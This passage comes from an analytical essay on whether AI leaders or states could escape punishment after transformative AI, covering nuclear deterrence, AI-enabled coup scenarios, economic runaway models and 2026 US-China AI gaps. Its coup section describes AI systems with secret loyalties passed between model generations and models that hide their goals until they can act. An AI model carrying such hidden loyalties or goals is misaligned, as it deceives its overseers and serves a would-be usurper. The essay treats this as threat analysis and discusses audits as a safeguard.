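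His figures support a smaller change than that. He predicts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold, which would bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. His evidence comes partly from the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and another 21 or 22 per cent on administration, sales and similar costs. If AI did all of this work at no cost, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. The rest of a tenfold saving would have to come from manufacturing, materials and parts. Pimpale argues that parts could become much cheaper too, since a device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware.

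Interceptors based in space also have to cover the whole planet, because the defender doesn't know where a missile will come from. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. Even at $100,000 each, they would cost $160 million, compared with $1 million for the missile in Pimpale's example. The interceptors would still cost more than the missile if the estimate were far too high. But a much richer country could pay the higher price, so the safety of deterrence depends partly on how far one economy could pull ahead of the others.

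### Control of the people who give the orders

Fearon makes an exception for mind control. If an AI could find the people who run another country's nuclear forces and brainwash or blackmail them, or do the same to its leaders, he isn't sure what anyone could do about it. He thinks the idea is far-fetched, and that such a power would cause much larger problems than the loss of deterrence.

Ordinary persuasion might achieve some of the same results. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a state that makes a series of demands, each too small to justify nuclear war, while its propaganda convinces the rival's elite that resistance is hopeless. Leaders could defend themselves with their own AI advisers, which would have the advantage of arguing for the truth. The author expects this to prevent complete manipulation, though a state without good AI would be more exposed. A state making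 such demands would also have to guess the rival's limit, which is hard because leaders have sometimes accepted large losses and sometimes reacted violently to small insults.

Control of the chain of command is a more realistic danger inside a single country. A government is very unlikely to buy the AI for its nuclear forces from a foreign rival, but it might well buy it from a domestic company. Isolating the system from outside networks keeps out foreign hackers, but it doesn't help if the system's makers built it to obey someone else.

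### Whether states have time to respond

Almost all of these defences take time to build. Winter-Levy said the result depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, a state could be vulnerable for a while even if it would have found an answer eventually. Rivals would notice the construction of a huge missile shield, but they might not notice that another state had suddenly become much better at analysing satellite images it already had.

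*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), gives an example of how quickly this could happen. If AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, then before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines first went on patrol, the science would have moved fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's life. The paper leaves open whether AI will speed up science this much and whether a decisive advantage is possible.

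States without advanced AI have more options than this example might suggest. Many ways to hide a nuclear weapon are simple, such as the road netting and fake launchers that Lalwani mentioned. Winter-Levy also expects political and institutional obstacles to slow the attacker, even if the technology arrives overnight, because a government would have to test the new system, revise its plans and persuade its leaders to risk the country on it.

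Fearon's conclusion is therefore likely to hold if the transition takes a decade or more. If it takes months, the argument depends much more on the attacker's unwillingness to trust an untested plan, and a leader who wrongly believed in the plan would not be deterred. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* reasonably distinguishes between countries. China could probably keep its deterrent because it has its own AI industry. Russia has a large arsenal but little ability to compete in AI, so its weapons might only delay the loss of its deterrent. Smaller nuclear states would be the easiest to disarm.

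### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. It did not gain control of the world. In those four years, communists took power in Czechoslovakia, and Stalin blockaded West Berlin for nearly a year.

Inability and reluctance both help to explain this. The United States had few bombs for most of the period, and the Red Army was still in central Europe, so a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in existence fell far short of near-total control. But Winter-Levy also said that American leaders didn't think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and didn't want to start another war or look like aggressors. To the extent that reluctance explains the result, the case shows only that one government held back, and it offers little reassurance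 about a leader with fewer scruples.

President Truman also had to win the 1948 election to keep his job, a limit that a leader who had escaped domestic control would not face. The bomb could not stop Soviet physicists from building one either. *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build superintelligence could sabotage its rivals and make its monopoly permanent. The American case is weak evidence about a technology that could stop rivals in this way, although it is good evidence that having a weapon first doesn't amount to control.

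### North Korea

North Korea defected and escaped punishment by force. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Its population is 7 per cent of the United States' and less than half of South Korea's, and Winter-Levy put those two countries' combined economies at about a thousand times the size of North Korea's. Fearon nevertheless considers it quite secure against invasion, because its enemies can't be sure of destroying its weapons before it uses them. Kim Jong Un also probably cares more about staying in power than they care about removing him, so he is likely to accept more risk than they will.

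North Korea's nuclear weapons may not be the only thing deterring an invasion. As Fearon acknowledges, Seoul is close enough to the border for North Korea to do terrible damage to it with conventional missiles. Whichever weapons matter more, North Korea can inflict enough harm to make an invasion not worthwhile, even though it dominates nobody. The second premise of the reply, that an actor needs near-total control to remove everyone who can punish it, is therefore false where punishment means force. The actor needs only enough destructive power to make punishing it not worthwhile.

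North Korea has not escaped other kinds of punishment. The UN Security Council has imposed sanctions on it since 2006, and China has influence over it through coal and food. Its nuclear deterrent also doesn't protect everything it might want to do with its army, because a threat to use nuclear weapons is most believable when the regime's survival is at stake and would be much less believable over a minor dispute.

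### How a company leader could escape the state

The head of an AI company has no nuclear weapons. If they broke the law, the police could arrest them, and if the company resisted, the government could seize it. *AGI and World Government* considers a private company less likely to dominate the world than a government project, because the company's own government starts with far more force, can watch the company, and can step in when it becomes too powerful. Fearon's argument is about what protects states from other states, so it doesn't apply to a company leader unless that leader gains control of a state or has one on their side.

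Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how this could happen. Historically, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and their refusal has been an important limit on power. The report identifies three ways in which AI much more capable than today's could remove that limit:

- **Openly loyal AI.** Institutions could replace their staff with AI systems that obey one person. A head of state might demand this from the military, for example, on the grounds that the law already makes them its commander. People who might have refused an illegal order would no longer be there to refuse it.
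- **Secretly loyal AI.** A company head could order AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would then pass it on. If the military later bought systems descended from these, it would be buying the company head's soldiers. Researchers have already built models that hide their real goals until a chance to act on them arises, but inserting such a loyalty into a major AI system without anyone noticing would be very difficult at present.
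- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have AI for hacking, weapons design and political strategy that nobody else could match. The rising cost of development could leave only a few leading projects, and within each project the automation of research would leave fewer employees who knew what its systems could do.

These conditions reinforce each other. A company head whose staff had been replaced by obedient AI could build secret loyalties into AI systems without any employee noticing, and superior AI would make those loyalties harder for outside auditors to detect.

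The report describes several ways a company leader could take power. The leader could activate secret loyalties in the military's systems, or hack the military's robots and drones, which might share weaknesses if the same AI had designed them. A leader with enough factories could also secretly build a private army. In one of the report's scenarios, a company grows rich by automating work and makes large numbers of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive orders the robots to build tiny drones that attack officials and then patrol the capital. The leader wouldn't necessarily have to defeat the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

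The scenarios show that such a coup is possible in principle, but not how likely it is. All of them require AI far more capable than any that existed when Forethought published the report, and most require a military that has already automated much of its work. Forethought thinks the right safeguards could reduce the risk to very low levels. It recommends that militaries buy from several suppliers, that outside experts audit models for hidden loyalties, and that no one person command enough military AI to stage a coup. Companies with similar capabilities could also help expose or resist an attempt by one of them. The argument is most worrying when one company is well ahead of the rest and its government depends on it.

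### Ruling a nuclear-armed state

After a successful coup, the new ruler would control the courts and police that might have punished them. If AI systems could do the work of the people taking part in strikes and protests, those actions would have less effect, and the ruler could even replace the supporters who helped carry out the coup. Few people inside the country could then impose a serious loss on the ruler.

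If the country had nuclear weapons, invading it would also be very dangerous for other states. The ruler could deter them without being certain that the launch crews would obey. Foreign governments would only have to believe that the crews might, because a small chance of losing several cities would outweigh most reasons for removing a usurper. This argument follows from Fearon's, though Forethought's coup report doesn't include it.

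The foreign response to two earlier coups fits this, although the countries differ in many other ways. When General Pervez Musharraf took power in Pakistan in October 1999, the year after the country tested nuclear weapons, the Commonwealth suspended Pakistan from its councils and the United States imposed sanctions, but nobody tried to remove him by force. In Haiti, which had no such weapons, soldiers overthrew the elected president in 1991, and the United States sent troops to restore him in 1994.

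Other states' deterrents might also restrain this ruler less than they would an elected one. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues, in a reply by its author to comments, that automation would make it easier for leaders to risk their civilians' lives, because they would no longer need those civilians to run the economy. The threat to destroy a city restrains a leader who needs its people or cares about them. A ruler in a deep bunker, with factories spread across the country, might not care enough about them to be deterred.

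Other states could still cut off trade. *AGI and World Government* mentions the threat to withhold components needed to make computer chips, which could force a leading country to share its technology. How much this would deter someone considering a coup depends on how much they would value controlling one state without trade. In the earlier model of a power grab, with V at 100, g at 1, L at 10 and r at 0.5, a failed attempt leaves the leader 4 worse off on average. If the leader has a 1 per cent chance of near-total control, the expected payoff of trying is about −3, so the threat of punishment is enough to deter the attempt.

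Now suppose that the leader also has a 10 per cent chance of seizing one nuclear-armed state, worth 50 to them before other states respond. The expected payoff becomes 1 + 5 − 3.56, or about 2.4, so the attempt is worthwhile. To deter it, the other states would have to impose losses of more than 24 on the new ruler, about half of what the state was worth. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a leader can have a reason to defect without expecting anything close to total control.

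A government can still, in principle, use force against a company for an ordinary defection, such as dropping a safety pledge. For a power grab, the second premise fails when the punishment is force, because control of one nuclear-armed state could protect a leader from arrest and invasion even if every other country remained independent and hostile. The premise can then hold only if other kinds of loss are large enough to matter, and a coup in the country that leads in AI might soon remove the threat of those losses too. Forethought's coup report warns that, if AI progress were fast enough, the leaders of such a coup could go on to gain control of the rest of the world.

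## How likely one winner is, against several

An actor could also get beyond punishment without force, by growing so much faster than others that nothing they did could hurt it. The reply's third premise, that near-total control is unlikely, therefore depends on economics as well as weapons. It depends on whether a lead in AI tends to grow or fade, and on how large the leads are now.

### How a lead could grow on its own

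Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, starts from the fact that economies have so far grown roughly exponentially, with output doubling about every thirty years. Two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size, so if the American economy is eight times as large as Britain's today, it would still be eight times as large in a century.

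AI that could do all cognitive and physical work might change this. A rich country today can build more factories but can't quickly produce more people to work in them. If it could build robots and the AI to run them, extra output would buy extra labour, which would produce more output, and growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly. He describes the faster kind of growth with the equation

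Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k measures how strongly size feeds back into growth. Differentiating gives dY/dt = kY², so the growth rate, which is (dY/dt)/Y, equals kY. An economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The consequence is easier to see with the equation turned upside down:

1/Y(t) = 1/Y₀ − kt.

Every country's 1/Y, where Y is its output, falls by the same amount each year. The largest country starts with the smallest 1/Y, so it would reach zero first, and its output would then be infinite. The equation must fail before then because the economy runs into physical limits. The gap between the countries at that point is what matters.

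Suppose, as an invented example, that the leader produces 60 units, the rest of the world produces 40, and k is 0.001 a year. The two economies initially grow at 6 and 4 per cent a year. The leader produces 150 units and the others 67 after ten years, 600 and 100 after fifteen, and 6,000 and 118 after sixteen and a half. The leader's share has risen from 60 to 98 per cent, although neither side has attacked the other and both economies have grown throughout.

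The leader in this example had to start with more than half of world output. The United States produces about a quarter. Countries that trade freely with one another grow roughly as a single economy, so if the rest of the world formed a trading bloc, it would outgrow the United States. Davidson thinks AI could plausibly lift the American share above half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. (A 25 per cent share can't rise eightfold, but multiplying odds of 1 to 3 by eight gives 8 to 3, or 73 per cent.) China might pass half instead if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-up. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

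No country makes everything it needs. The chip industry is the clearest case, because essential steps take place in several countries. A leader that stopped trading would have to recreate the steps done abroad. Davidson supposes that cutting off trade reduces everyone's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would keep its share of world output and its higher growth rate, and if its output doubled every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss. A credible threat to stop trading might be enough to win it better terms.

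This works only if the loss falls about equally on both sides. If a leader with 55 per cent of world output lost two thirds of it while the others lost half of theirs, its share would drop to 45 per cent, and the others would then grow faster. A country that leads in AI but buys its chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML and many of its chips from Taiwan could easily be the more dependent side.

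### Copying

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is technological diffusion, the spread of a leader's technology through trade, copying, spying or published results. A leader has to discover each new technology, while a follower can start from something that already works. Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century because they could adopt what others had invented. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, with a graph of its performance against the computing power spent on each answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce.

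A government that wanted to prevent this would have to keep out spies and hackers. It would also have to stop its companies from selling access to their models, since rivals can train on the outputs, and from exporting any robot or chip that a competitor could take apart. These sales would make the country richer in the short term, and its companies would compete to make them.

Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if American companies have a large lead, because most of the world's workers and factories are elsewhere. An American AI might teach workers in a German factory to build better robots, which would then be in Germany and could help build the next generation. The factory's owner might keep most of the profit if several American companies were competing for the business, whereas a monopolist could take most of it. Davidson tentatively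 concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies that extended their export controls on chips is the most likely to attempt this. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also attempt it, and would have fewer competing interests to satisfy.

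An intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI, could make diffusion much less of an obstacle to a single winner. Suppose the leader's research goes a hundred times faster than before, while engineers elsewhere still need six months to learn to copy a new product by taking it apart. In those six months the leader would make fifty years of progress at the old pace, so the copy would be obsolete before production began. Leaks might stop too, because AI systems would hold the secrets that thousands of employees hold now, and they don't change jobs or talk about work with friends. The leader's AI would probably also be better than anyone else's at keeping hackers out.

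This reply assumes that engineers elsewhere have no comparable AI. If they do, it speeds up their work too, and copying should stay easier than inventing because the copier has a working example to study. Followers may also learn less from spying than from products and publications, which a leader can withhold only by giving up sales. Copying would be harder for a follower whose AI was a few months behind if AI improved enormously in those months, because the follower would have much weaker tools. But software progress would have to slow down eventually, and the follower would soon have equally good AI once it did. The follower could then still catch up, unless machines could build more machines so quickly that the leader already had an overwhelming number of factories and robots.

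### A company on its own

Davidson estimates what a single company would need to become the one winner. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would also need more than half of the world's physical capital (factories, machines, buildings and the like), which he puts at about $400 trillion. The company could not buy that much, since even spending $1 trillion a year would barely make a difference. It would have to build machines that built more machines. If it started with $1 trillion worth of these machines and they doubled every month, it would own $512 trillion worth after nine months.

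The calculation is generous to the company, as Davidson says. It assumes that the company already has $1 trillion of capital and keeps its monopoly for nine more months, while the rest of the world's capital stays at $400 trillion. Growing from $1 trillion to $400 trillion takes about 8.6 doublings, so the result is very sensitive to the doubling time. Davidson had estimated elsewhere that physical capital would double about once a year after AGI. At that rate, the company would own about $1.7 trillion after nine months, and it would need to keep its monopoly for more than eight years to reach $400 trillion.

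He originally bet against monthly doubling for this reason, but has since edited the article to say that the relevant technology is whatever would exist after a software intelligence explosion. That technology could be far more capable than AGI and might design machines that replicate much faster. He therefore finds the scenario more plausible, though he still calls it unlikely. The company would have one advantage over a country because its single management could refuse any sale that would help competitors.

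The leading company's government might also intervene. Davidson expects it to have very strong reasons to, because a company adding hundreds of trillions of dollars' worth of robots would be acquiring the industrial base for an army. Suppliers could hold out as well. ASML might prefer to wait six months and do business with the runner-up rather than help the first company become unbeatable, or it could demand a large share of the profits in return for its help. The company could try to develop its own version of ASML's machines, but the calculation leaves no time for that.

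### Making a lead permanent

A growing lead would still be temporary if the technology eventually stopped improving, because the others would later reach the same limits as the leader. Davidson's second argument concerns what the leader might do before the others caught up. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect the rest would have vastly more energy than everyone on the planet uses.

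Going to space might not turn a modest lead into a large one. A country with 60 per cent of world output might be able to claim only 60 per cent of the solar system, particularly if other countries understood the stakes and resisted. Davidson leaves open whether the first arrival could take nearly everything. But a proportional claim would be enough to preserve a lead. If a country claimed 90 per cent of the resources in space while it temporarily had 90 per cent of world output, the others could later copy all of its technology and still have only a tenth of the energy.

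This changes how long the others would have to punish a leader. If they fell behind, they couldn't count on recovering their strength and punishing it later.

### RAND's model of a runaway lead

Sytsma (2026), an economist at RAND, examines the same problem in *Decisive Economic Advantage* with fewer assumptions about how fast growth can become. He asks when a temporary lead in AGI starts to widen by itself, so that the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time. He calls this a decisive economic advantage. Unlike a decisive strategic advantage, it concerns only income and doesn't imply that the leader could coerce anyone. He cites Davidson's work and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who argued in 2019 that decisive advantages could emerge even if technology improved gradually.

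The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them: x, in the quality of their AI; z, in how widely they use it; and h, in the hardware they have to run it on. Each is the logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of zero means that the blocs are equal. The leader has a head start for some months. Once it is over, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the gaps change according to

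dx/dt = λ₁x + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ₂z

dh/dt = λ₃h + μy,

where y is the gap in income. Each λ (numbered here for convenience) is the rate at which a gap would grow or shrink if nothing else affected it. Diffusion makes it negative, and a value of −0.14 means that the gap halves in about five years. The other three terms can widen a gap. The more a bloc uses its AI, the more it learns about improving it (β). Better AI is also easier to put to use (ρ), and a richer bloc can buy more hardware (μ).

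If hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, the follower catches up when both of these conditions hold:

λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁λ₂ > βρ.

A lead can therefore keep growing even if the AI spreads to rivals. If λ₁ = λ₂ = −0.2, either gap would halve in three and a half years if left alone. But if β and ρ are both 0.9, βρ is 0.81, far above λ₁λ₂ at 0.04, and the lead grows. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel. If both λ values are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1, βρ is only 0.005, below λ₁λ₂ at 0.0625, and the follower catches up.

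A hardware shortage can protect the leader, even though it also keeps the leader from using AI more widely than its data centres allow. The leader has more income to spend on data centres, which lets it use more AI, learn from using it and earn still more. This process runs away when βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ). If λ₁ and λ₃ are both −0.2, β is 0.9 and μ is 0.1, the condition holds, because the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02.

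The third route is an intelligence explosion, which makes λ₁ positive. Better AI then makes AI improve faster, so any gap in quality widens on its own. Sytsma assumes that λ₂ is always negative, so λ₁λ₂ is negative and the second condition can't hold, whatever the values of β and ρ. In this case, slow investment only delays the widening of the income gap.

So the follower's prospects are good if AI doesn't accelerate its own improvement, if copying is quick, if companies learn little from having more customers, and if the leader doesn't put much of its extra income into data centres. Nobody knows most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges and looked at the result after twenty years. The table shows the shortest and longest head starts.

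| Head start | Investment | Follower catches up | Gap widens, but stays below 100-fold | Leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

These figures should not be read as the chances of a decisive outcome, as Sytsma warns. He drew λ₁ evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50. Five eighths of that range is positive, and a positive λ₁ always produces a runaway lead, so more than 60 per cent of the simulations were bound to diverge whatever the other numbers were. The upper limit also depends on a guess. He starts from estimates that automation would make software progress several times faster, then assumes that half of that progress matters for the quality of AI and that rivals cannot copy a quarter of the speed-up. If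 they could copy all of it, an intelligence explosion would not widen the gap.

Extreme inequality was much more likely in simulations with an intelligence explosion. Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 included one. Given the range of λ₁, about 2,500 of the 4,000 simulations should have included an explosion, so roughly 78 per cent of those reached the gap, compared with 82 of the 1,500 or so without one, or about 5 per cent. In this model, economic feedback alone can produce a runaway lead but rarely an extreme one within twenty years. Sytsma's short essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives the median time to a 100-fold gap as about 10 years with an explosion, though some cases took only three, and about 14.5 years without.

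He also simulated a follower that responds once the leader's income is five times its own. One response restricts the leader's access to advanced chips, supply chains and new data centres together. In the simulations that would otherwise have reached a 100-fold gap, the strongest version prevented it 93 per cent of the time without an intelligence explosion and 12 per cent of the time with one. Acting earlier raised the success rate with an explosion to about 25 per cent. The other response, keeping the leader's AI out of third countries' markets, succeeded in 19 per cent of cases without an explosion and less than 1 per cent with one. A leader who expected an explosion would therefore have little reason to fear late economic sanctions.

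The model leaves out third countries, alliances, armies and AI that escapes its owners' control, and it assumes that AI can replace human workers completely. Even a 100-fold income gap would leave the leader well short of near-total control, since North Korea deters enemies more than 100 times richer than it is. Such a gap would do more to protect the leader from commercial punishment. If a bloc with 100 times the follower's income spent a tenth of it on hardware, it would invest ten times the follower's entire output every year, and losing the follower's trade would hardly matter.

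### The gaps in late 2026

Both analyses depend on how far behind followers are and whether they are keeping up. The best-documented gap is between closed models, which companies sell access to, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The best closed models are American, and many of the best open-weight ones are Chinese. In May 2026, Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the most capable models by an average of four months since January on its general capability index. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the average at three months.

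The lag was longer on some narrower tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put it at about seven months in September 2026 on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, and at six to seven months in October for hacking and other cyber skills. By December, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones across dozens of tests.

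Other figures make the gap look smaller and the trend look better for China. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis, which found that the performance gap shrank to 6 per cent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by China Daily, put the gap at around 3 per cent. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in the result, but percentages are also hard to interpret because they depend on how difficult the test is. A test that nearly every model passes will show a small gap even between models released a year apart. By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index kept by the company Artificial Analysis, and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, which is 28 per cent lower.

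Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which gives those scores, reports that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. The United States had tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. American developers had also made distillation (training one model on another's outputs) harder. Artificial Analysis had changed its method as well, which accounts for a small part of the difference.

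How much China's position depends on copying matters for Davidson's argument. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind but would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if their makers couldn't follow American companies closely. Besides using distillation, Chinese companies can adopt efficiency methods that American companies have already proved, buy the same training data more cheaply, read the same research posts and benefit from spying. If the estimate is roughly right, a leader that stopped this diffusion could about double its lead without doing any better research.

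American companies could reduce this help without meaning to. If they held back new models for another six months of safety tests, Chinese companies would have only older models to learn from, and ChinaTalk expects the real gap to stay about the same or widen. A public promise to release models slowly could therefore strengthen the leader's position.

America's lead over China in computing power is larger than its lead in models. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance and China 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. By early 2026, American companies controlled about 70 per cent of the computing power used for AI and Chinese companies about 10 per cent, according to *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Colin Kahl, a former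 senior Pentagon official. In December, 80,000 Hours put the American advantage at about 16 to 1. The three figures probably don't measure the same thing, so they can't establish a trend, but all three indicate that China achieves its results with a fraction of America's computing power.

Country totals also don't show that the American share is divided among several developers and cloud companies, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. To gain the monopoly in Davidson's example, one company would have to outbid or absorb some of the world's richest firms.

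Automated research may already be widening the leader's margin, but these figures can't show whether it is. Epoch AI's general measure rose by only a month between its two estimates, and the longer lags come from different tests. Tom's Hardware attributes a nine-month lag to chips and distillation. If automated research were the main cause, the company benefiting from it should also be pulling away from its American rivals. In November, OpenAI, Google and Meta all still ranked above the best Chinese model, so several companies remained near the top. But companies do their research with internal models, and a lead that began there might not show up in public rankings until it was already large.

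Whether a lag of several months matters depends on how fast output is growing. The table shows how many times larger the leader's output would be at any moment if the follower's output took the same path a fixed number of months later.

| Time for output to double | Leader 6 months ahead | Leader 13 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 3 months | 4 | 20 |
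| 1 month | 64 | about 8,000 |

At today's rate of growth, a six-month lead gives almost no advantage. The advantage would still be modest if output doubled every year, which is how fast Davidson first expected physical capital to grow after AGI. The present gap between American and Chinese AI would become a gap in industrial power that might put one side beyond the other's reach only if output doubled every few months or faster. Stopping the follower from copying would then matter a great deal, as the last column shows.

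### Estimates of the outcome

Explicit probabilities are rare. One forecast posted online gives a two in three chance that the leading project will try to bring about a unipolar outcome, in which a single state gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to control the future. It gives a one in three chance that the project will aim for a multipolar outcome, in which no state has such an advantage before the end of the century. The forecaster puts the chance of existential catastrophe at three in four if the project aims for a unipolar outcome, mainly because a race leaves little room for safety work, and at one in four if it aims for a multipolar one. Together, these estimates imply about a 17 per cent chance that one state wins, a 25 per cent chance that power stays divided, and a 58 per cent chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI.

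The forecast is easy to misread because its figure of two in three is only the chance that a state tries to dominate the others. Among the outcomes that humanity survives, one state wins in 40 per cent and several keep power in 60 per cent. The calculation treats every attempt that avoids catastrophe as a success, so allowing for attempts that simply fail would raise the chance of a shared outcome. On the other hand, the forecast counts some unusual cases as multipolar, including a state that wins outright and then gives up its power. It covers only states with nuclear weapons, not companies.

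Kahl doesn't give a number. He thinks the most plausible outcome is an asymmetric bipolarity, in which the United States and China each lead in different parts of AI. American companies would keep the best models and the most computing power, while Chinese companies would supply cheaper technology to much of the world and put more AI into factories, vehicles and machines. This division would break down if very capable AI could quickly design better factories and robots, because a lead in models would then become a lead in everything else. Kahl wrote soon after the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell one of its more advanced chips to approved Chinese customers, a decision he thought made a divided outcome more likely. The tighter rules on rented computing power later in the year should have the opposite effect.

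The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, is sceptical of the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. He sees no race with a clear end point and thinks power stations, factories and the spread of AI through society will matter at least as much as superintelligence. Segal treats superintelligence as possible but uncertain. If AI becomes able to improve itself rapidly, he expects countries such as India, Japan and South Korea to fall behind for good. That would reduce the number of powers but could still leave two.

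A shared outcome is more likely than a decisive one, at least in the first years after AGI. For one actor to pull away completely, AI would have to accelerate its own improvement, machines would have to multiply within months, and the leader would have to stop others from copying it. Its rivals would also have to let this happen while they could still prevent it. These four conditions aren't independent, because an intelligence explosion would make the others easier to meet, so multiplying their small probabilities would understate the chance of a single winner. Present gaps are a poor guide to which outcome will happen, because a follower six months behind is close in today's economy but might be too far behind to catch up in one that doubled every month.

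### One company, one state or one bloc

Who could still punish an AI leader depends a great deal on who wins. A bloc is probably the easiest winner to imagine, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output and restrict chip exports to China. If such a bloc outgrew everyone else, the head of an American AI company would still face American courts, allied regulators and competitors inside the bloc. Countries outside it would lose their power to punish that person, but they might never have had much. For the company's head, a win by one bloc would therefore be close to a win by several powers. The bloc might split later, with a majority of its members trying to outgrow the rest.

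If one state won, its government could still arrest the head of the company that built its AI. Foreign governments and rivals would have little power left, so punishment would depend on whether that government wanted to punish someone whose technology had made it supreme. The head of the winning state would have only domestic opponents, courts and elections to fear. If one company won, its head would have only colleagues inside the company to fear.

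The chance that somebody gains near-total control is therefore much larger than w, the chance that a particular leader gains it by defecting. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a single winner is 40 per cent, that the winner would be a company one time in ten, and that five companies are equally well placed. Each company's chance is then 0.4 × 0.1 ÷ 5, or 0.8 per cent. In the earlier model of a power grab, where others punish a failed attempt half the time, this is low enough to restrain a leader who values control at 100, for whom the limit was 3.8 per cent, but not one who values it at 1,000, for whom the limit was 0.4 per cent.

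The figure also depends heavily on how a leader sees the race. Someone who thought that the winner would be a company one time in four, and that theirs had an even chance of being that company, would put w at 5 per cent. That is enough to make defection worthwhile even at the lower value. Leaders whose companies are furthest ahead are the most likely to believe this, and an internal lead would give them good reasons that outsiders couldn't check.

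## Which partners would remain and what they could still do

If no company or state wins outright, a leader who breaks a promise will still have to deal with rival companies, governments, suppliers, employees and the public. The reply's fourth premise is that those who remain would punish a defector, which they can do only if they still have something to withhold or can take something away. A sanctioning partner is an actor that still deals with the defector and could impose a sanction. A partner might come through transformative AI unharmed and keep trading with the leader, yet lose the ability to impose a sanction.

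### Measuring leverage

A partner's leverage is how much it can lower the leader's payoff when the leader responds as well as possible. This is the same loss that made the threat of punishment work in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, calculated for one partner at a time.

Most partners hurt a leader by withdrawing something, so their leverage depends on how quickly the leader can replace it. Suppose a supplier's parts are worth 10 a year to a company, and developing a substitute costs 2. The table shows what the company loses if the supplier cuts it off. The last column gives the largest gain from defection that the threat of a cutoff deters if the supplier carries it out half the time.

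| Time to find a substitute | Loss to the company | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 32 | 16 |
| 1 year | 12 | 6 |
| 3 months | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 1 month | 2.8 | 1.4 |

The supplier, its factory and its grievance are the same in every row, and only the company differs. Transformative AI might design a substitute, train people to make it and fit out a factory much faster, so it could move a company from the top row to the bottom without anyone attacking the supplier.

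Partners' combined leverage also depends on whether the leader can replace one with another. If two suppliers can each meet all of a company's needs, they can stop production only by acting together, because the company could buy everything from the other if just one refused. But a company needs both chips and electricity, so whoever controls either one can stop production alone. A long list of surviving partners is therefore weak evidence that a leader has much to fear.

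### Rival companies

Rivals can take a leader's customers, hire its engineers, sue it, publish evidence against it or refuse to deal with it. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models, saying that OpenAI had broken its terms of service. The sanction did OpenAI little harm because OpenAI had comparable models of its own.

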